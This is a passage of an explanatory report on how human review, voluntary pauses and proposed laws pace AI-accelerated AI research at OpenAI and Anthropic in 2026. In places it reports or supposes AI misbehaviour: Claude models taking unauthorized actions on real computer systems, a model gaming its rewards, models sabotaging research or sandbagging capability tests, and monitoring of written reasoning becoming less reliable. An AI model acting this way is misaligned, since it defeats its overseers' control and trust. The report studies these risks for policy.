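The new safeguards continue to use computing power after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers, in which models produce answers and take actions. With a fixed number of chips, a job made up entirely of monitored inference would get through only 83% as much work (1/1.2). Over twelve weeks, it would lose as much work as in a complete two-week stop. The actual loss is smaller because reinforcement learning also uses chips to update the model, and the overhead varies between jobs.

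The monitoring system also adds a new point at which people can halt research. AI classifiers monitor each job, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Most work never waits for a person, but frequent false alarms could interrupt research and make the check useless. In a post reproduced on the blog thezvi, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator from OpenAI, warns that people tire of false or minor alarms and stop looking.

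Much of the delay in July and August came from engineering work, such as isolating jobs from the internet and from one another. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, so agents may shorten this part of future pauses, but judging whether a model is safe enough for training to resume could become harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as models improve. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as expecting AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring." If that is right, human judgment will limit the speed of AI research even after AI has taken over the engineering.

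### Did the next release slip?

OpenAI acknowledges that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company launched it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 45 days after the container shutdown, so the two holds together can't have delayed the launch by more than 45 days. The delay could be much shorter, since OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date.

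The hold on the large training run may have mattered more for later models. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the slowdown would affect "further-out releases." In September the company decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier it would have been ready without the summer's holds, because the decision about GPT-6.1 and ordinary changes of plan also affected the schedule.

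### Anthropic's halts

In mid-August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt of several weeks in the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning on unreleased models. The halt followed cybersecurity tests in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems.

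Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments were still on hold until an improved automatic monitor was ready, and others until a person reviewed them. Anthropic didn't publish data on its chips, so it isn't clear whether its researchers moved them to other work, as OpenAI's researchers did.

A shortage of human review directly caused an earlier halt at Anthropic. By spring 2026 the company was making training environments faster than it could check them. Automatic tools flagged suspicious ones, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, but a person had to judge each flag. Flawed environments began to accumulate because staff could not remove or repair them fast enough. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass the new review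 before entering another training run.

This is the growing backlog described in the simple model of a reviewer's queue, and Anthropic dealt with it by stopping new arrivals to the queue. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The delay was useful because a faster review would have left many of these faults in training. But human review was not a reliable safeguard, because reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

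Anthropic also lost time in February, when it found signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

On November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of press reports, reports that the delay is six weeks and that smaller research projects will continue. It also describes a lasting rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next one. Unlike a single pause, this rule would delay every generation of models. It would lengthen a two-month development cycle by nearly a quarter, unless researchers could do the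 same work with the previous model while they waited.

### Will companies stop, and does a partial stop work?

These cases are evidence that a company will sometimes keep a human step that delays its research. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back important training for weeks while competing with each other and preparing to go public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, good pacing means taking as long as necessary to meet a reasonable safety standard.

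How much this evidence shows about future pauses depends on why the companies stopped. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's holds a substantial step, but thinks the company had little choice because its models were misbehaving and its supervision was inadequate. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that OpenAI can't survive by selling unreliable products, so fixing the problem is part of its business. Under either explanation, a company would stop when continuing threatened its own interests, but there is little reason to expect it to stop when the danger is still hypothetical or falls mainly on other people. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence on that point, since Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it.

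A voluntary hold is also easy to withdraw. OpenAI's framework required the August hold, but the company was already rewriting that framework when it described the summer's pauses. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

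The opposing reading is that a partial stop leaves gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* draws this conclusion from the chip data, noting that the restricted computing went elsewhere within OpenAI even though the company wanted the restriction to work. OpenAI expects the same to happen whenever new controls take effect.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the hold's purpose. OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments, and moving chips to weaker models doesn't conflict with that goal. A hold meant to slow AI progress in general would have to cover something that most research needs, such as the container service in July or the total supply of chips. Even then, it would not affect competitors' research.

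## Proposals to make human approval compulsory

A company that halts its research voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. Several proposals would take away that choice by requiring human approval, or a fixed wait, before AI does more of the work of improving AI. As of early December 2026, none of them is law.

### The 2024 statement

The simplest proposal came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that an AI system should copy or improve itself only with explicit human approval and help. The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Silicon UK's *AI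 Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

This would be a research gate, since a company that uses one model to build a better one is creating a more capable system. The delay would depend on what a person has to approve, which the statement doesn't specify. One signature for each new model might take a few hours every few months. Approving every change to the code would bring back the review backlog that Anthropic ended by having Claude do most of the checking. AI companies could also argue that they already comply, because people still decide which models to train.

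### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defense of a thesis. Gillian Hadfield, one of the group, took part in the Beijing meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

Independent auditors pick a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The auditors examine the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect of the contribution.

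The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice, which leaves the team little time to cram. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work.

The required understanding has three tiers:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, of how the code behaves, and of the process and decisions behind the work.
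- **Familiarity** with the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding** of the model's internal workings and the root causes of its behavior. The team needs to know only as much about these as the industry generally does.

If the team fails the audit, it must stop developing the contribution until it has corrected the problem. Until then, the company must also pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use. A team with a less serious gap gets a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release systems, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. A team that passes loses little more than the time it spends in the audit meeting.

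Sampling keeps the total delay small. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
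| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The audits are a good way to discover that a company is losing its understanding of its own research, but they don't stop most of the poorly understood work. If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, the company has only a 1% chance of getting through 17 audits unnoticed. But if it completes 1,000 contributions a quarter, 250 of them would fail, and the 17 audits would catch about four.

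No AI company has tried these proposals. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months and take about 150 hours of the company's staff time, or about 7 hours per audit. The pilot would not restrict development.

Binding audits could cause much longer delays if many teams failed them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Cherny as writing in July that Anthropic had automated to the point where people manage agents "by exception". They also quote Roon as saying that OpenAI's researchers now have little choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output. Teams that work this way might often fail audit questions about how their code behaves. Their company would then have to slow down until staff could explain the work, or press for a lower standard.

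### Compute caps and a nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, would restrict chips and models instead of testing researchers. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead, Dean and Larsen, August 2026) responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

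One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would be funding research that its competitors could use for free.

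Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the chips would. On that assumption, a company that now devotes half its chips to capability research would face an effective fivefold cut in that research. The cap would apply only to research, so companies' releases would not be limited.

Another option is a lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is also a research gate. The public would probably get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, which is the reverse of the usual order. The lag would also delay when AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Auditors inside the companies would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

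Amodei has proposed a shorter lag. In September, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make them safer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and instead asks Congress for a "speed limit" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Companies would wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The 14-day rule that Anthropic adopted in November is a voluntary version of this.

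### The effect of a lag on slow and fast cycles

Suppose that each generation of models makes research twice as fast as the one before. A company that needs 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its newest one would need 360 days with the help of the previous one. If the company has to wait 60 days before using the newest model, its researchers complete a sixth of the work (60/360) with the previous one during the wait. They then finish the other five sixths in 150 days with the newest model, so the cycle takes 210 days instead of 180.

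Now suppose the company needs only 30 days with the newest model, and therefore 60 with the previous one. The researchers finish the next model on day 60, just as the newest model becomes available. The cycle has doubled, and the researchers never use a model to build its immediate successor.

The same method gives the effect of other lags, if research takes twice as long for each generation by which the model is out of date:

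| Lag before a new model may do research | 180-day cycle becomes | 30-day cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 187 days (4% longer) | 37 days (23% longer) |
| 60 days | 210 days (17% longer) | 60 days (twice as long) |
| 9 months (270 days) | 315 days (75% longer) | about 128 days (over four times as long) |

A 60-day lag adds 30 days to both the 180-day and the 30-day cycle, so it slows the shorter one proportionally far more. If research had to stop completely during the lag, the cycles would take 240 and 90 days. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that the lag has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest and the risk is greatest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should also find the rule easier to accept, because they would expect it to change little.

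In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, a lag sets a minimum for τ, the time an improvement takes to increase research capability. More chips or faster agents can't lower that minimum. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that "paced" research might still improve AI much faster than today's research does.

Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations would bring AI beyond human control, the waits would add only 84 days, even if progress stopped during them. In the worked example, progress continues at half speed during the waits, so the gain is 42 days. At that speed, 60-day waits would add about 180 days, half of the shorter delay that Amodei hopes for, so reaching that delay would also require other limits.

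### Capability checkpoints

One proposed limit is the capability checkpoint. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes Amodei's version, in which a company could not train or deploy a model beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The checkpoint would not delay a company that had already made those gains, but it could delay others indefinitely.

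Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei's plan would also require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers could block internal training as well as releases, so research would also depend on their approval. The resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack this power.

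Somebody must decide what counts as a matching gain in safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Giving a regulator this decision by law would address much of this objection, though companies would still lobby over the thresholds.

### Bills before Congress

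*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

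Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Because the requirement applies to release, researchers could presumably keep using the model while the regulator considered it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would intervene before a model is released. It would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Their presence would not necessarily delay anything, but the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A company near such a limit would have to slow its development even if it had no plans to release the new model.

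Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. In that time, a company on a 180-day cycle would complete three generations of models, and one on a 30-day cycle would complete eighteen.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it would let a regulator block dangerous models, but it lacks MONITOR's licensing system, so a release would normally go ahead unless the regulator intervened.

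The White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits may lose its lead to a competitor. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of this pressure. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. A national law would remove much of this pressure among American companies, because they would all have to wait.

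An American requirement for human approval would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from copying the abilities of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, so the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up even if American development halted. The US government could lift the requirement if China came close to catching up. Amodei would also tighten controls on exports of AI chips.

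The strength of this reply depends on how far Chinese progress would slow. In the worked example, a nine-month lag delays each generation by 135 days on the 180-day cycle. If Chinese companies kept to their present schedule, two generations would erase even an eight-month lead. The AI Futures Project itself thinks that restrictions in the United States alone can gain at most about a year.

### Approval without understanding

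It is easier for a law to require that someone sign an approval than to require that they understand what they are approving. Comprehension audits check for that understanding, but they need auditors as expert as the researchers, and few organizations have them. Those organizations also depend on AI companies for access, which could make them reluctant to fail a team. Bodkin and colleagues would ideally make these audits mandatory and not let companies choose their auditors.

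Government officials who approve releases would face a similar difficulty. If a model passes even the hardest test, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, testers can't tell officials the full extent of its abilities.

Rules about chips and model age take less expertise to enforce. An auditor can check when a model finished training without understanding how it works. But these rules are crude. The AI Futures Project says that a constant cap on research computing provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable.

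Its preferred system would limit risk directly. Several outside organizations would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require companies to stay below a threshold, such as 1% a month. A company could then continue at full speed when it had a strong case for safety, and would have to stop using a model it caught sabotaging research. This system relies entirely on the outside organizations' judgment. The group warns that companies could pressure these organizations, or that a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked.

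### Moving work outside the gate

Researchers can also continue with models that the rules don't cover, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. A lag allows this on purpose, since it is meant to keep the newest model out of research. A cap on research computing is harder to avoid this way because it covers work with every model.

Companies could still prepare for a cap by generating training data in advance, or they could sell computing power to another company that would use it to produce data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Under rules based on capability, a company might deliberately make its model perform badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks and seeing whether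 hidden ability appears.

Exemptions for safety research create another loophole. Parekh reports that Anthropic's researchers may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Some of that work may also make future models more capable, and an outsider would struggle to tell how much. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if companies could exploit them too easily.

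## Anthropic's overall pace in 2026

Compulsory waits and caps on research computing respond to a concern that AI is speeding up its own development. If human steps had already been limiting its speed, faster AI labor should not have sped it up much. One test of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

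### How METR measured the pace

METR studied Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

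The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

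Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

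Most of the METR team settled on a speedup of about 2x, partly because of evidence they could not publish, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so if the pace doubled, AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

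### How much of the cycle human steps could have filled

If research became S times faster overall, Amdahl's law implies that any steps that did not speed up took at most 1/S of the original time in total.

| Estimate of the speedup | Largest share of the old cycle that unchanged steps could have filled |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 91% |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 71% |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 53% |
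| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 34% |

The main estimate implies that human steps that did not get faster took up at most about half of the cycle before the acceleration. The lowest estimate is consistent with almost any share.

Even a true doubling of the pace doesn't show whether human steps now limit it. If human steps took five days of a ten-day cycle and AI has reduced everything else to almost nothing, the pace has doubled, and human steps now keep it from rising further. If human steps took one day and the other nine days of work now take four, the pace has also doubled, but it could double again before human steps set the limit.

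The table is based on the assumption that each cycle produces the same amount of progress. But one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. A team that tests ten ideas instead of one between meetings can learn more from each cycle, even if the meetings are no closer together. Slow approvals could therefore have taken up more of the old cycle than the table allows.

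Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring of 2026 and halted some reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. These pauses may have slowed its progress somewhat, but they did not prevent the acceleration that METR measured.

### Bottlenecks in the year ahead

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion as "no foreseeable bottlenecks." *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists computing power and data among the factors METR considered.

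Human approvals and expert grading are not among those examples. METR may have considered them too, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottleneck analysis, along with key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers.

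Readers can infer that METR, which had unusual access, looked for bottlenecks and did not expect one to stop the acceleration soon. But they can't tell how close any step was to becoming a limit, or whether METR was assuming that AI would take over the human steps. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

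In a redacted disclosure in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that Anthropic might plausibly exceed that factor overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

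METR has reasons to be both cautious and lenient. It took no payment for the assessment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic. It also acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Progress where people grade least

METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, so human grading should delay progress least on these tasks. In the earlier example of 50 experiments in a row, making each experiment ten times faster made the project four times as fast when it had a scoring rule, but only 1.8 times as fast when an expert graded every result.

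Progress on messier work could therefore have accelerated less than the index suggests. METR gives this as one reason its estimate may be too high for AI progress as a whole. Epoch AI's hand-graded tests did separate two models that its standard index rated about equal.

The result is better evidence about decisions inside the company. Someone still had to choose experiments, allocate chips and approve large training runs for the models that scored so well. If those decisions had severely slowed the work, automatic grading would not have removed the delay.

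### Tadepalli's case for research compute

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after counting growth in research compute, which is used for the many experiments that precede the training of a final model.

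Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. With the same amount of research compute, progress becomes K^0.55 times as fast, so a doubling requires K to be about 3.5. But researchers who produce more ideas also have more use for each chip. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion to K. The speedup is then:

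K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

A doubling now requires a K of only 2. Labor accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%, based on their exponents. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% to AI labor and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

The assumption of proportional growth follows from the formula if every additional chip costs the same. One more chip adds progress in proportion to (labor/compute)^0.55. When AI doubles labor, an additional chip adds more progress, so a company that buys chips until the value of one more falls back to its price doubles its compute too.

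Additional chips probably do get more expensive, because the company must buy them in a tight market or take them from customers and large training runs. In the same model, AI's share returns to 50% if the cost of an additional chip rises by only 15% with each doubling of research compute. If the cost doubles each time, AI's share is 62%. The claim that compute mattered is therefore more robust than the claim that AI's share was below half.

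Spending data lend the argument some support. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, these figures include compute used to serve customers. Research compute must also have grown faster than before to explain an acceleration, since steady growth would already have contributed to the old pace. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

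Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher: "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." If the quotation is accurate, it supports Tadepalli's point about compute, but it also lists ideas as a bottleneck, and people still largely supply those.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra chips. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI gave its researchers more experiments to run, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. The distinction matters for policy because limits on research compute, which Tadepalli favors, would then slow the acceleration even if AI labor kept improving. On either view, people kept up well enough for the extra labor and chips to be useful.

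### Cotra's extrapolation

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the same doubling and estimates a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument has three steps. First, a model's capability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that they must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

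Second, better algorithms come from both labor and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight and assumes no extra compute for experiments, so labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Third, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks researchers may need an uplift of about 10 after several months to sustain the new pace.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR considered this very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions and were judging their own speed. Under Tadepalli's method, an uplift of only 2 explains the same doubling, so the pace alone is weak evidence of how much faster researchers have become.

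Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which researchers think, read, speak and type ten times faster. If research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, people could then spend at most 4 hours choosing, checking and approving for each 40-hour week of work at the old pace. At a hundredfold uplift they would have 24 minutes. They could spend longer only if extra work of other kinds made up for some of the missing judgment.

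For each better AI to keep speeding up research until superintelligence arrives within a year, as the naive extrapolation predicts, AI would have to take over more of the human steps as the work around them gets faster. METR did not find that AI had done so yet. It understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

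Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but as weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. He argues that a doubling rules out the view that compute was already a severe bottleneck, but that compute could still become one later. The same reasoning applies to human approvals and grading.

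Davidson also points out that some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. To the extent this explains the doubling, researchers became less productive than Cotra's calculation implies, and the doubling is weaker evidence about whether human steps can keep up.

### Much more code, twice the pace

Anthropic's code per engineer grew far more than its pace of progress. Accounting for other work and compute explains most of the difference. Kwa's simple formula estimates a researcher's uplift as the square root of the rise in code. Greenblatt's formula then raises that uplift to the power 0.55 to estimate the pace of research, assuming no extra compute.

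| Quarter | Code per engineer | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| First of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Second of 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Third of 2026 | 45× | 6.7× | 2.8× |

The average pace over the four quarters is 1.9 times the old pace, the same as METR's main estimate. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic may have counted code differently in the last quarter, and because the formula covers software progress, which has to more than double for overall capability to double. Still, the result shows that a huge rise in code is compatible with a twofold rise in pace.

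Scarce compute and human work both keep the pace from rising as much as the amount of code. Kwa's formula holds everything except coding constant, including the time people spend thinking, discussing and deciding. In the second quarter's figures, that assumption reduces the gain from 8 times to 2.8 times, and the limit on compute reduces it to 1.8 times. By this calculation, human work held back more of the potential gain than chips did, but only because Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time on work other than coding.

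The third explanation is low-value code. If half of the new lines added nothing to research, the second quarter's rise in useful code would be fourfold and the pace would be about 1.5 times the old one. Kwa gives examples of such code from METR, including a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks. The totals for code and progress can't show which of the three explanations matters most.

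### Measures that could separate the explanations

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. Several concern human oversight, which they define as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much a company could provide with its experts' knowledge, its people's time and its monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight the company actually achieves.

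AI agents produce more work to review and may make errors that people find hard to notice, but they also free researchers' time for reviewing, keep extensive logs and can help with the checking. A company that has the capacity to review this work may still skip reviews to save money or through negligence.

The distinction explains why pace alone can't show whether people still perform a step. Suppose 12 items a day need review and people can review 10. If the company requires review of every item, a backlog grows and research slows. If it lets two items a day through unread, research keeps its pace but the oversight gap grows. METR's doubling is consistent with people having either kept up or checked less.

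Two of the proposed measures would help to identify the limit: how researchers divide their time, and how the company distributes its compute. One would expect roughly these patterns:

| Main limit | Researchers' time | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More time ranking experiments that compete for chips | Approved experiments wait in a queue |
| Human steps | More time reviewing, grading and approving | Chips stand idle or run minor jobs while results await a decision |
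| Low-value code | More time directing coding agents | Coding agents' use grows much faster than research experiments |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution, and the split of research spending between capital and labor relatively easy to track. Time allocation takes somewhat more work to track. Companies could give sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, which would partly address Anthropic's concern about helping competitors. The three measurements that Anthropic proposed in September cover AI's share of research, oversight of its agents, and compute allocation, but not how its researchers spend their time.

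The most labor-intensive measure is a retrospective, in which a company rechecks AI-generated work and counts the defects its reviewers missed. If reviews became faster and the share of missed defects stayed the same, the company removed a delay without weakening the check. If that share rose, some of the extra speed came from checking less carefully.

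## AI 2027 and other takeoff scenarios

Takeoff scenarios describe, with dates, how AI might go from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. They try to show what would happen to the human steps if research ran twenty or two hundred times faster, which can't be seen from a doubling of the pace at one company. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, although their median dates were somewhat later.

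AI 2027 tracks the speed of AI research with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would without it. A multiplier of 10 means one month brings about ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but leaves out growth in computing power, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of past progress.

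### January to May 2027

In January 2027 the multiplier is 3. OpenBrain is training Agent-2 and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. A footnote in *AI 2027* puts the cost at $4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. By willdepue's estimate, that is more than half of what all AI companies together now pay outside data suppliers. The recordings don't delay Agent-2, because OpenBrain trains it continuously, updating it every day with data that the previous day's version generated.

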